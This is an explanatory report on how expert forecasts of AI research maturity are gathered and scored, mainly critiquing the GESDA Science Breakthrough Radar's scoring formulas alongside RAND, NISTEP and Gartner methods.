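# Expert forecasts of how soon AI research areas will mature and how much they will change: how they are elicited and how reliable they are

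## What does it mean to ask how mature an AI research area is?

Funders, governments and diplomats regularly ask researchers when a field of artificial intelligence (AI) will produce its next major advances, and how much difference those advances will make. The answers come from surveys, expert panels and forecasting platforms, and cover periods ranging from the coming year to the middle of the century. Many of the questions ask how mature a whole research area is, meaning how far a field or sub-field of AI research has come towards the major advances that people expect of it. Surveys often express maturity as the number of years left until those advances.

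The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a Swiss foundation, publishes the annual Science Breakthrough Radar, which uses surveys to map the advances scientists expect in 5, 10 and 25 years. In the current edition, GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers see generative AI, which produces new text, images and code, as already mature. It also reports that significant advances in world-modelling and embodied AI are "close to 10 years away and highly uncertain". A world model is a system's internal representation of its surroundings, which lets it predict the effects of its actions. Embodied AI acts on the physical world, usually through a robot.

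The rest of the chapter makes this verdict harder to interpret, because GESDA lists major advances in generative AI still to come at every horizon. It expects new architectures that learn from smaller and more diverse datasets within five years, and models that combine different kinds of information more effectively within ten. Its entry for 25 years is "adaptive creativity". An area with 25 years of expected advances ahead of it is not nearly finished, so "mature" must mean something else here. The word has at least four possible meanings.

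Calling an AI research area mature can mean that its science is settled, so that researchers know why a capability works and what principles its successors will rest on. According to GESDA's chapter, researchers do not yet know this about a chatbot's ability to answer questions in fluent prose, so by this test the capability is immature. The chapter describes the technology underlying today's AI as still "in its infancy", finds language models weak at causal reasoning, and suggests that further progress may need conceptual breakthroughs.

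Maturity can also mean technical feasibility, the point at which something can be done at all, whether or not anyone uses it. Chatbots clearly meet this standard, since they already answer questions in fluent prose. Reliability outside the laboratory is a harder standard to meet, because chatbots are opaque, prone to bias, and "hallucinate", meaning they state falsehoods fluently. A chatbot may be reliable enough to draft a letter but not to check a drug dose, so its maturity in this sense depends on the job.

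The last meaning is adoption, the use of an advance in ordinary practice outside research. Chatbots and coding assistants are already built into search engines and office software, so the capability is feasible and widely adopted, but its reliability is uneven and the science behind it is unsettled. Steam engines similarly pumped water out of mines for about a century before thermodynamics began to explain them. The four meanings therefore can't be treated as stages in a single sequence, which is roughly how technology readiness levels, the engineers' scale from basic principle to proven operation, treat maturity.

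Some apparent disputes between experts come from confusing these meanings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND with text drafted by language models and checked by researchers, separates three stages. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people deploy it in products and workflows. Later it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. The study gives the example of a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do most economically valuable work as well as a person) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when the capability will exist and the economist is predicting when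 it will affect labour.

The length of the gaps between stages is disputed. Sarma and colleagues note that when American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. ChatGPT, by contrast, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But user counts measure adoption, while the factory figures measure its economic effect, so the fast adoption of chatbots is weak evidence that their economic effect will also come fast.

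Rating a whole area adds another difficulty, because its parts may not be equally mature in any of the four senses. Generative AI, for example, covers chatbots, image generators, coding assistants and early agents that carry out tasks with limited supervision. A respondent who calls it "already mature" is giving a kind of average over these, and each respondent has to decide privately what to average.

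### Anticipation and forecasting

GESDA calls its work anticipation rather than forecasting, by which it means setting out a range of possible futures without claiming which is the most likely. It stresses that people who see several possible futures can still make decisions that influence which one they get. According to GESDA's *About the Science Breakthrough Radar*, the trends in the Radar "are not absolute predictions" and may develop in unforeseen ways. In a longer essay on its approach, GESDA warns against treating projections as facts, and warns that publishing them may make the future look less open than it is.

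A forecast, by contrast, gives a date or a probability for a stated event, so someone can later check it. For embodied AI, the Radar's five-year horizon includes "early advances in robotic reasoning and planning". It is hard to see how this entry could turn out false, because some advance in robotic planning will always qualify as early. A forecast on the same subject might give a 70% chance that, by the end of 2030, a robot will load the dishwasher unaided in at least eight out of ten kitchens it has never seen before. At the start of 2031, someone could use trial results to check whether this had happened.

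In the foreword to its report on the 2025 summit, GESDA (2025) points out that the 2021 Radar anticipated conversational AI a year before ChatGPT reached the public. This gave diplomats who read the 2021 edition useful notice of the right subject, but it is weak evidence that the Radar is accurate. The claim omits both the probability and the horizon, and a map that places an advance ten years off when it arrives in one is right about the subject but wrong about the timing. The Radar also covers so many subjects (43 in the present edition, each at several horizons) that some entries would come true under almost any method of choosing them. Testing the method would require also counting the entries that did not come true, but an entry that is labelled only as possible isn't wrong if the advance never happens.

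Outsiders can examine whom GESDA asked, which subjects it left out, and how it turned discussions into text. GESDA (2025) has set up a committee to review the Radar's content and methodology, with an official meeting planned for February 2026. Such a review can find gaps and biases, but it cannot supply a score.

In practice, anticipation and forecasting are hard to tell apart, partly because of GESDA's own wording. "Close to 10 years away" reads like a forecast, but it gives no probability and doesn't specify a precise event. The press release for the current edition, from GESDA (2025), calls some of the advances "not merely theoretical possibilities, but imminent realities". Yet GESDA's *2026 Executive Summary and Highlights* says that in AI it is "extraordinarily difficult to know what's coming next". A minister who reads only the press release will come away more certain than the method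 justifies.

Planners can prepare for scenarios without agreeing on their probabilities, as defence ministries do. Sarma and colleagues recommend using even numerical AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. But a planner with a limited budget cannot prepare equally for everything, and putting more money into one scenario than another implies a judgement about how likely or how bad it is. If the planner leaves the probabilities unstated, they still affect the decision and are harder to correct.

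### Scoring a forecast

Surveys and panels usually combine many individual answers into one published figure, called an aggregate forecast. The most common method is to take the median, the middle value when the answers are put in order. If five researchers say that an advance is 3, 4, 5, 8 and 40 years away, the median is 5 years and the mean is 12. The median is more stable than the mean because one extreme answer barely changes it.

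A median can also describe a single researcher's forecast, which causes some confusion. If she spreads her probability over many years, her median is the year by which she gives the event an even chance. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The figure means an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and an equal chance of it arriving later or never, not that researchers expected it in that year.

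Experts can also be deeply split in a way that a median doesn't show. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly, asked how likely AI was by 2040 to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, a quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher and another quarter at around 30% or lower.

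To score such a forecast, someone must first decide whether the event happened. This decision, called the forecast's resolution, follows rules that the organisers set beforehand. For the mathematics question, the rules would have to settle whether a proof counts once it is announced or only once mathematicians accept it, and how much human help the system may receive. Good rules make a question answerable, but they also narrow it. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this is one reason forecasting platforms give earlier dates for AGI than surveys do, since it is easier to pass a concrete test than to achieve the broader goal it stands for.

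A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 80% of the events given an 80% chance should occur. Checking this takes many resolved forecasts. A single event is weak evidence of calibration, since something with a 20% chance happens one time in five. Calibration is therefore hard to assess on the largest questions, such as when AGI will arrive. Researchers know a great deal about AI systems, but nobody has a record of predicting AGI because it has never arrived before.

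The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For one forecast it is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose each of three forecasters gives ten events the same probability, and eight of the events happen.

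| Stated probability | Score for an event that happens | Score for an event that does not | Average over the ten events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The forecaster who said 80% scores best, although the one who claimed certainty was "right" eight times out of ten. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Besides calibration, the score rewards giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. A forecaster who gave 95% to the eight events that happened and 20% to the two that did not would score 0.01. Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions were, so comparing two groups is most informative when both answered the same questions.

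None of this applies to a list of possible futures, because the formula needs a probability, p, and anticipation doesn't provide one. A long-range forecast does provide one, but a probability for 2050 can't be scored until 2050, so the score is of little help to someone who must decide now.

### Who asks, and what they decide

The Radar has public backers. GESDA's *Acknowledgements* name the Swiss Confederation, the Canton of Geneva and the City of Geneva as its founders and public contributors. The Radar is intended for diplomats, policy-makers, scientists and executives, and in *The Anticipation Summit* GESDA promises to help leaders align "national, corporate and philanthropic agendas" with what scientists expect. GESDA credits the Radar with "supporting" a resolution on neurotechnology at the United Nations Human Rights Council, and work on applications of quantum algorithms through the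 Open Quantum Institute at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. This leaves open whether either would have gone ahead without the Radar.

GESDA also uses researchers' ratings to direct its own anticipation work. It combines them into a score for each topic, the Anticipation Potential, and prioritises the topics that score highest. Generative AI loses points because it is mature and its effects are relatively well understood. This is sensible for a body that wants to start international talks before a technology arrives, since chatbots are already in use. But by GESDA's own description of the science, a research council would be wrong to take "already mature" to mean "the science is settled" and cut its grants.

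Forecasts of AGI have a partly different audience. Sarma and colleagues write mainly for the United States government, including Congress and the national security agencies, but also for research funders and AI companies. They argue that each decision should be based on the stage most relevant to it. Safety and security measures have to respond to what a system can do, because a dangerous capability may cause harm before many people use the system. Policy on jobs and schools can wait for measurable economic effects, which leaves more time to observe and adjust. They report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

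Even a forecast of the right stage may not help an official decide what to do. If she knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening, she still doesn't know whether a new law would lower that chance to 10% or leave it at 20%. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different level of investment or a diplomatic agreement. These questions are harder to score because only one of the conditions will occur.

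## How does the GESDA Radar turn researchers' opinions into a score?

GESDA builds the Radar in two stages. For each topic, a small group of researchers describes the advances it expects, and a larger group then rates the topic in a survey. GESDA combines the ratings into a score called the Anticipation Potential, which sets how far the topic sits from the centre of the Radar's star-shaped chart. According to GESDA, the further out a topic sits, the more important researchers think it is for society to anticipate its development now. However, in the two formulas it has set out in detail, GESDA infers that importance from answers to other questions. One of these asks how long it will be until major advances, and a longer time has raised the score in one edition and lowered it in another.

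### Topics, workshops and briefs

GESDA found its original topics through its own academic network. In 2020, it brought together 68 experts and held nine workshops and more than 22 interviews to list topics that deserved closer study (GESDA, 2022). Many newer topics began as essays that GESDA invited from specialists. Each topic now has a committee led by an academic chair, who works with GESDA to choose the four sub-fields to cover.

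The choice of sub-fields affects a topic's score, which is the average of its four sub-field scores. In the 2026 edition, the sub-fields of AI are generative AI, world-modelling and embodied AI, AI for science, and AI foundations. An earlier AI chapter by GESDA, probably from 2023 because it places the public release of chatbots "last year", divided the field into deeper machine learning, multimodal AI, intelligent devices and alternative AI. If AI's score changed between the two versions, either the new sub-fields or a shift in opinion could explain the change. Topics also overlap. GESDA's *Science Anticipation* currently lists robotics and embodied intelligence as a separate topic, so researchers rate embodied AI under two headings.

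According to GESDA's current methodology, the workshops take place online and last between two and four hours, which leaves 30 to 60 minutes for each sub-field. Participants receive three questions beforehand:

- What research opportunities and potential breakthroughs lie ahead?
- What theoretical and practical challenges stand in the way?
- When might researchers meet those challenges, and with what consequences for the field over the next 5, 10 and 25 years?

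A lead discussant opens the session on each sub-field with a short presentation, and then the chair invites everyone to join the discussion. In 2022 GESDA held 20 such workshops with 104 participants to cover ten new topics, or about ten people per topic.

GESDA describes the workshops as driven by opportunity rather than narrowly focused on risk, and all twelve horizon entries in the AI chapter (four sub-fields at three horizons) describe progress. In the 25-year entry for AI foundations, models aligned with human values and democratic ideals become standard. No entry covers the possibility that researchers fail to achieve this or that the field stalls. The horizons therefore cover only possible advances, a narrower range than the possible futures GESDA says it wants.

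GESDA's writers turn each discussion into a brief, which the participants can edit before the chair signs it off. The workshops don't aim for consensus, and GESDA says it carries divergent views forward. The running text of the AI chapter does include some disagreements, such as whether approaches based on language models can extend to images and three-dimensional worlds. But each horizon has only one storyline, so someone who reads only the timeline won't learn about that dispute. GESDA publishes the participants' names without attributing any statement to them, which encourages frankness but prevents outsiders from checking who expected what.

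### What respondents read before they answer

The survey reaches many more researchers than the workshops, but GESDA first primes respondents with the four sub-fields and the significant developments that the workshop expects in each. They then answer questions that GESDA describes as neutrally framed.

The list of developments may anchor respondents' answers, even if the questions are neutral. Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a figure or example they have just seen. It is most likely to affect the timing question, because the workshops place advances at 5, 10 and 25 years and the survey then asks respondents to place them on nearly the same scale. GESDA does not specify in its description whether respondents see the workshops' dates. If they do, some will probably repeat them.

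Even without dates, respondents can infer from the list what counts as a major advance. In AI for science, the workshop's 5-year entry is faster discovery in data-rich fields such as astronomy and genomics. Its 25-year entry is AI systems that generate and test theories autonomously. Two respondents could agree completely about what will happen and still give different answers. One who thinks mainly of the 5-year entry may answer that major advances are arriving now, since AI systems have already predicted the structures of nearly all known proteins, while another who thinks of the 25-year entry may answer 25 years.

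GESDA has a good reason to supply the list. Without it, respondents would each have to imagine the major advances themselves, and the average would mix dates for even more varied events. The list makes the answers easier to compare but less independent of the workshop. Several hundred researchers agreeing with a list they have just read is weaker evidence for it than if they had arrived at it themselves. GESDA could measure the effect by giving a random half of its respondents only the names of the sub-fields. If both halves gave similar dates, anchoring would be a minor concern.

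### The 2022 formula

In the 2022 survey, respondents rated the four sub-fields separately on most questions and the topic as a whole on the last. GESDA grouped the answers into four dimensions:

- **Timing** was the expected number of years to maturity, meaning to significant advances in the field, which GESDA converted to a scale from 1 to 10.
- **Transformational effect** was the average of three ratings: how far the sub-field converges with others, how widely its advances would spread across industries and countries, and how disruptive they would be.
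- **Awareness** was how widely people outside the specialist community already discussed the sub-field.
- **Existential impact** was the average expected effect on what it means to be human, on how people interact in society and on the sustainability of the planet. GESDA did not use "existential" to mean a risk of extinction.

GESDA then inverted the timing and awareness scales, so that nearer advances and less familiar subjects scored higher. Its reason was that both implied a greater need for anticipation. The score was a weighted average:

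Anticipation Potential (2022) = 0.75 × (inverted timing + transformational effect + inverted awareness) ÷ 3 + 0.25 × existential impact

Existential impact carries a quarter of the score, the same as each of the other three dimensions, which split the remaining 75% equally.

GESDA says it tested how much the relative results changed when the weights did, but its method section doesn't give the outcome. This would also be a less demanding test than reversing one of the scales, because a smaller weight on timing still favors nearer advances.

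GESDA's own commentary did not always follow the rule that nearer advances matter more. In notes on selected results from an early edition, GESDA concluded that the role of quantum effects in biology deserved more attention because of the uncertainty and the field's low visibility, even though researchers expected no major breakthrough for two decades. It also wanted considerably more attention for genetic enhancement, which researchers did not expect to become mainstream for another 20 years. Low awareness would have raised both fields' scores, but under the 2022 formula their long timelines would have lowered them.

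The same tension appears in the 2023 edition. GESDA presented the score as a way to overcome the common bias towards today's trends at the expense of longer-term developments, yet the score gives more points to nearer advances.

### The current formula

GESDA developed its current formula with Edouard Machery, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh. The formula has two halves. The first, the significance of possible advances, consists of research impact and impact on people, societies and the planet. The second, the potential for impactful action in the present, consists of timespan and openness.

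Research impact is the average of four ratings. Respondents judge whether advances could produce methods or findings that other disciplines can use, reshape the field's own concepts, open new areas of research, or give separate phenomena a common explanation. Wider impact is the average of three ratings, for people, societies and the planet. GESDA gives research impact as much weight as wider impact because it thinks researchers are best placed to judge research impact.

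Timespan is the horizon within which respondents expect major advances, from "now" through 5, 10 and 25 years to "beyond 25 years". Openness averages three ratings of whether the field still has several possible research paths, whether its theories remain unsettled, and whether its methods and instruments can still expand. The whole formula is:

Anticipation Potential (current) = (research impact + impact on people, societies and planet + timespan + openness) ÷ 4

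Timing still makes up a quarter of the score, but a longer wait now raises the score. Suppose two fields both score 0.6 on everything except time, on a scale from 0 to 1 and after any inversion of awareness. One field is at a distance of 0.2 from its major advances, and the other is at 0.8. The 2022 formula inverts these distances to 0.8 and 0.2, while the current formula uses them as they are.

| Field | Score under the 2022 formula | Score under the current formula |
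|---|---|---|
| Near (distance 0.2) | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65 | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50 |
| Far (distance 0.8) | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.50 | 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.65 |

Nobody in this example has changed their mind about either field, yet the two have swapped places.

The single answer about time also counts for more than any other. A rating of impact on societies is one of three in its quarter of the score, so it contributes about 8%, while each research-impact rating contributes about 6%. The numbers GESDA assigns to the five possible timespans therefore matter, but GESDA doesn't give them in its methodology. If they are evenly spaced, moving from 5 to 10 years adds as much to the score as moving from 10 to 25.

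In the current formula, the other components probably increase the effect of how far off a field's advances are. Under the 2022 formula, timing and awareness often offset each other, because fields close to major advances tend to be well known. Generative AI, for example, would have gained points because its advances were near but lost some because it was famous. The current formula combines timespan with openness. Fields whose advances are far off will often also have unsettled theories and several possible paths, so they would tend to score higher on both.

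GESDA explains the current direction by saying that the score measures "scope for action, not urgency". Urgency rises as an advance gets closer, while the scope for shaping it shrinks. For instance, an international agreement on embodied AI might take years to negotiate, and would probably be easier to reach before companies and armies had committed to particular designs. This is half of a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. A young technology is easy to steer, but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time people understand them, it is hard to change. GESDA has chosen to favour the period when steering is easier.

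That choice suits an organisation that wants to start talks early, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to what a diplomat should deal with first. The ranking also uses timespan and openness as proxies for the chance to do something useful. Respondents who expect major advances only after 25 years give a field the maximum for timespan, even if they expect the delay because research has stalled and no diplomatic initiative would revive it. GESDA could ask researchers directly whether action now would help, but they would then have to judge diplomacy, which is further from their expertise than timespan and openness.

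### When the direction changed

The essays and data that accompany the editions show roughly when the change happened. GESDA's labels are slightly confusing because it released the 2026 edition in October 2025, and some of its data files assign that edition's scores to 2025. The five editions up to that point are labelled 2021, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2026.

The 2023 edition listed the same four dimensions as the 2022 edition, including time to maturity and awareness. For the 2024 edition, GESDA replaced them with three: the uncertainty of future breakthroughs, how transformative they would be, and the opportunity for multilateral action to realise their potential. *Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator*, a profile by the digital policy observatory Digital Watch, also says that GESDA refined its method that year to focus on uncertain trajectories. GESDA's essay for the 2026 edition gives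 the same three dimensions.

That definition omits time to maturity, but GESDA still asked experts about it. In GESDA's *Futures Research*, a chapter with data from the 2024 and 2025 surveys, experts expect most breakthroughs within five to ten years. In the commentaries on the 2026 edition, GESDA's *Collective Intelligence* attributes a high score for the sub-field that studies how groups think partly to the lack of agreement on how to advance it, which makes its future more uncertain. In the AI chapter, GESDA says that generative AI's maturity limits its score, whereas under the 2022 formula, being close to major advances would have raised it.

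So the direction changed after the 2023 edition and no later than the 2026 edition. It most likely changed in 2024, when GESDA made uncertainty one of the three components, because distant advances are usually more uncertain than near ones. The explicit rule that a longer timespan raises the score appears only in the current methodology.

| Version | What the score combines | Effect of nearer advances |
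|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 editions | Time to maturity, transformational effect, awareness, existential impact | Raise the score (explicit for 2022) |
| 2024 and 2026 editions | Uncertainty, transformative effect, opportunity for multilateral action | Lower the score (evident from the 2026 AI chapter) |
| Current methodology | Research impact, impact on people, societies and planet, timespan, openness | Lower the score (explicit) |

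GESDA has not updated its explanation of the score's purpose consistently. Its essay for the 2026 edition still said that the score helps to identify where researchers feel "an urgency to anticipate" the changes that a field may cause, an interpretation that the current methodology rules out. GESDA also says that the current score is comparable from year to year, but this can only be true between years that use the same formula.

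### What the survey found about AI

The AI chapter contains elements of more than one formula. Its chart uses the current methodology's headings, "significance of possible future advances" and "potential for impactful action". But the written verdict mentions uncertainty, awareness and the need for multilateral cooperation, and the current formula has no question about awareness or cooperation. The verdict can't come from the 2023 edition either, if that edition's AI chapter had the older sub-fields. It fits the three-part definition in the 2024 and 2026 editions, so it is most likely based on the survey behind the 2026 edition. The mention of awareness is also consistent with that edition, since GESDA wrote in its 2026 essay that the score helps show whether researchers believe others are already dealing with a field's effects.

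GESDA calls generative AI mature and reports high awareness of its effects. It places significant advances in world-modelling and embodied AI close to ten years away. Researchers expect work on AI foundations to keep evolving and to affect other fields. Of the four sub-fields, AI for science has the greatest need for multilateral cooperation.

Under the current formula, some of these findings would count differently. Generative AI's short timespan would still lower its score, but its fame would no longer matter. The expected effect of AI foundations on other fields would count towards research impact. The need for cooperation in AI for science would no longer count, although it may be the finding of most practical use to a diplomat.

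GESDA presents the AI scores on charts and explains them in words, and the ten-year estimate is the only figure in its written verdict. Data files for other topics contain numerical scores. Collective intelligence rose from 0.508 in 2024 to 0.5243 in 2025, and futures research rose from 0.519 to 0.6073. These rises, about 0.02 and 0.09, are smaller than the 0.15 that each field in the worked example gained or lost when only the direction of timing changed.

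The 2024 score for futures research may belong to a predecessor topic, because GESDA lists futures research among the topics that were entirely new to the 2026 edition. Or GESDA may use "new" loosely, since it also lists Advanced AI as new, and that topic was already on the 2022 Radar.

### Who answered the survey

For the 2022 edition, GESDA contacted 8,680 researchers between April and June, and 743 replied, from 70 countries. GESDA gives the response rate as around 6.3%, but 743 out of 8,680 is 8.6%. It doesn't explain the difference, though it may have counted only complete answers or contacted more people than it states. At either rate, more than nine in ten did not reply. If researchers who are enthusiastic about their field were more likely to reply, the ratings of impact would be too high.

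Each score is based on the opinions of a small number of people. In 2022, there were on average between 20 and 27 respondents per topic, if each rated only one. The figure is a range because GESDA's text refers to 37 topics but its chart shows 28. GESDA's *Executive Summary* (2023) lists 525 survey respondents and 42 topics, an average of 12.5 per topic on the same assumption.

Later totals cover all contributors, so it is harder to tell how many answered the survey. GESDA's *Facts and Figures* (2024) lists 706 scientists from 60 countries for 40 topics. For the 43 topics of the 2026 edition, *Facts and Figures* lists 757 scientists from 58 countries, but that page attributes the total to the 2024 edition, apparently because someone reused the older wording.

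With samples of this size, chance alone can produce visible changes from year to year. Suppose 20 researchers rate a topic and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of the average, which is how much it would typically vary between samples of 20, is then 0.2 ÷ √20, or about 0.045. The standard error of the difference between two years' averages is about 0.063. The rise in the score for collective intelligence is well below 0.063, and even the rise for futures research is less than one and a half times that figure. The standard deviation of 0.2 is an assumption, but the true value would have to be far smaller for the fourth decimal place of a score to be meaningful.

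Averaging also removes the disagreement that the workshops try to preserve. A field that every respondent rates 0.6 gets the same score as one that half rate 0.2 and half rate 1. Readers who see a middling score for an AI field would want to know which of these patterns produced it, because some researchers expect the present approach to keep working and others expect it to need replacing.

### Stated limitations and the High-Level Review

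In 2022 GESDA acknowledged three weaknesses in its method. A small part of its academic community had chosen the topics, which biased the selection towards the interests and worldviews of those involved. The people in its workshops and surveys did not represent any defined group of experts, though GESDA said they were not meant to, because it wanted diverse opinions. Most respondents were experienced researchers based in Europe and North America. GESDA's country table lists 193 scientists at institutions in the United States and 49 in the United Kingdom, compared with 11 in South Africa and 6 in South Korea.

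GESDA attributes the geographical bias partly to its subject, since frontier research takes place in the most advanced laboratories. It also worked with the publisher Frontiers to select experts by publication record and citations, which favours people with long careers at well-funded institutions. GESDA's defence is reasonable for questions about when an advance will arrive, but much weaker for questions about how it would change societies, because a strong publication record in machine learning doesn't give someone special knowledge of how AI would affect schools or courts in another country.

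Because the sample is not representative, GESDA can report that the researchers who answered see generative AI as mature, but not that AI researchers in general do. Openly inviting a wide range of experts is a good way to collect ideas that a workshop has missed, but a numerical score would be easier to interpret if it came from a smaller sample with known selection rules.

GESDA began the High-Level Review of the Radar in July 2025. Stephen Toope, head of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, chairs the ten-member committee, mostly university presidents and other leaders of research institutions. At the October 2025 summit, according to GESDA, the committee heard from the chairs of two of the Radar's own committees and from a United Nations official, who spoke about the gap between scientists and policy-makers. The full review meeting followed in February 2026.

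The committee considered whether the Radar covers the most transformational areas of research, how flexibly it takes up new ideas, whether its format serves its purpose, how well GESDA works with researchers, and how effective the method is at identifying future breakthroughs. In its account of the review, GESDA says that the process produced expert recommendations to guide the Radar's future, but it doesn't list them or say whether the committee assessed the change in how timing counts.

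## Can maturity be judged separately from impact?

The Radar's score combines ratings of timing and impact, which assumes that researchers can judge the two separately. This is difficult because anyone who estimates when a "major advance" will arrive must first decide what counts as major, which is partly a judgement about impact.

Suppose two researchers agree that a capability scores 20 on a 100-point scale today and will gain 10 points a year. One thinks it will become important at 50 points, the other at 90. Each works out the date in the same way:

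Years to go = (required score − current score) ÷ points gained per year

The researcher who requires 50 points answers three years, and the one who requires 90 answers seven. In a survey, they would seem to disagree about the pace of research, although they expect the same pace. A pessimist who requires only 50 points but expects gains of about 4.3 points a year would also answer seven. Nobody could tell from that answer alone whether a researcher had a high standard or expected slow progress.

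The choice of standard affects the forecast date more when progress is slow. At 10 points a year, the two standards are met 4 years apart, but at 5 points a year, they are met 8 years apart. Forecast dates for a slow-moving area can therefore vary widely even if every respondent expects the same progress.

### Why the two judgements run together

Survey designers sometimes make the impact part of the event that experts are asked to forecast. Japan has surveyed experts about future technologies roughly every five years since 1971. *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019), from Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), covers "agricultural robots to replace humans", which respondents expected to be technically possible in 2026. It also covers AI, robots and connected devices that dramatically improve farm productivity and eliminate labour shortages, which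 respondents expected in 2029. The requirement for a dramatic improvement may explain some of the three-year difference, but the topics belong to different fields, so different people probably rated them.

Another of NISTEP's topics describes a society in which AI can automate most work and about 30% of the working generation does not work. Respondents who give a date for this are forecasting capability, adoption and employment at once. A respondent who expects the automation by 2035, but expects people to find other work, would have to answer that the event will never happen.

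Some surveys have the opposite problem: they date a "transformative" change without measuring its size. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey about five scenarios, ends with the advice to treat AI progress as something that will transform society "by the end of the decade", but by design it draws no conclusion about the economic impact.

When a research area is broad, a respondent may also rate the maturity of one part and the impact of another. She may call generative AI mature because she is thinking of chatbots, then rate its impact as high because she is thinking of creative systems that don't exist yet. Both answers are reasonable, but someone who combines them would wrongly conclude that she considers the same technology both mature and high-impact.

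Impact is also harder to judge when applications are far off. In its early notes, GESDA called the disruptive potential of quantum effects in biology hard to assess because applications were about 25 years away. A low impact rating for such a field may mean only that respondents couldn't picture the applications. The same notes put ocean stewardship 10 to 15 years from maturity and suggested that this "perhaps reflects" the enormous disruption that would follow if people failed to protect marine resources. As worded, this explains the date by how much is at stake, which has no obvious bearing on how long the research will take.

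Finally, a generally good opinion of a field may raise both ratings, which psychologists call the halo effect. In 1920 Edward Thorndike found that when army officers rated their men on intelligence, physique, leadership and character, the ratings were more alike than he thought the qualities themselves could be. In 2000 Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson similarly found that people who read that a technology had high benefits tended to judge its risks to be lower, although the text did not mention risks. Neither study tested experts rating AI research areas, so a halo effect is plausible there, but its size is unknown from these results.

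The halo effect and differing standards bias the relationship between maturity and impact ratings in opposite directions. A researcher with a high opinion of robotics may rate its advances as both near and important. A researcher who counts only very important advances as major will expect them later. If both kinds of researcher answer a survey, the two effects could cancel out and make the ratings appear unrelated.

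### Separate dates for feasibility and use

One remedy is to ask for two dates, as NISTEP does. The first is for scientific and technological realisation, which NISTEP defines as "the establishment of a technological environment" and which is close to technical feasibility. The second is for social realisation, when people can use the technology in products or services. NISTEP asks about importance separately.

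The 2019 survey covered 702 topics in seven fields. NISTEP received answers from 6,697 people in the first round and 5,352 in the second, when respondents saw the earlier results and could reconsider. For the date of technical realisation, NISTEP offered five-year bands up to 2050, plus "already realised", "2051 or later", "will not be realised" and "don't know". The last two options let people who doubt an advance say so without giving a late date. But a median date that left out everyone who answered "will not be realised" would look too early.

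NISTEP asks about the two stages separately, so it can also ask what each one requires and find differences that a single question about maturity would hide. For a system that uses AI to draft and amend laws automatically, 64% of respondents said that technical realisation needed new legal rules, and 77% said that social realisation did.

The dates for technical and social realisation are often very close. In NISTEP's list of the two most important topics in each field, 14 in all, the gap ranges from one to three years and averages two, which is less than the width of a single answer band. Respondents may have anchored on their first date and added a little. But NISTEP's definition would also produce short gaps, because social realisation requires only that people can use the technology. A robot on sale to farmers would count even if few of them bought it. The second date is therefore closer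 to availability than to adoption, and it does not measure impact.

The importance question doesn't fill this gap either. NISTEP asks how important the topic is to Japan now for achieving the society the respondent considers desirable in 30 years. An advance that would cause great harm might score low, although its impact would be large. Importance is also rated for Japan, whereas technical realisation counts if it happens anywhere in the world. Dividing importance by the number of years until realisation would therefore give a number with no clear meaning.

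NISTEP's eighth survey asked about scientific, economic and social impact for whole areas but about dates for individual topics, so an advance's date could not be matched with its own impact. South Korea's latest national survey does match them. According to *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation* (Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare, 2023), experts gave each of 241 future technologies an importance rating and a year of realisation. But the organisers also wanted to predict "tipping points", when a technology becomes widespread and affects people's lives, which again combines adoption with impact.

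NISTEP kept importance and timing separate in its twelfth survey, which covered about 836 topics and looked ahead to 2055, according to the invitation to respondents, *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024). The project also included a separate study of the futures that young people and citizens want, according to *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測* (2026), a Japanese article on the overall report that NISTEP published in March 2026.

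### Grids of benefit against time

A second remedy is to show the two judgements on a grid instead of combining them. The best-known example is *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024* (2024) by Gartner, a technology research and advisory company, which sorts AI techniques by expected benefit, from low to transformational, and by years to mainstream adoption. A manager can see that a technique is far off but potentially important, which a single score would not show.

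The time axis depends on Gartner's hype cycle, a model in which enthusiasm for a technology rises to a peak, collapses into a trough and then recovers as people learn what it is good for. Mainstream adoption begins at the final stage, the "plateau of productivity", when about 20% of the target audience has adopted or is adopting the technology. Gartner's years to maturity therefore measure adoption, and can differ greatly from years to a scientific advance. In June 2024 Gartner put embodied AI two to five years from mainstream adoption, although it said the technique was still in laboratories and used by under 1% of its audience. GESDA's respondents put significant advances close to ten years away. The estimates differ partly because Gartner defines embodied AI to include virtual assistants and video-game characters as well as robots.

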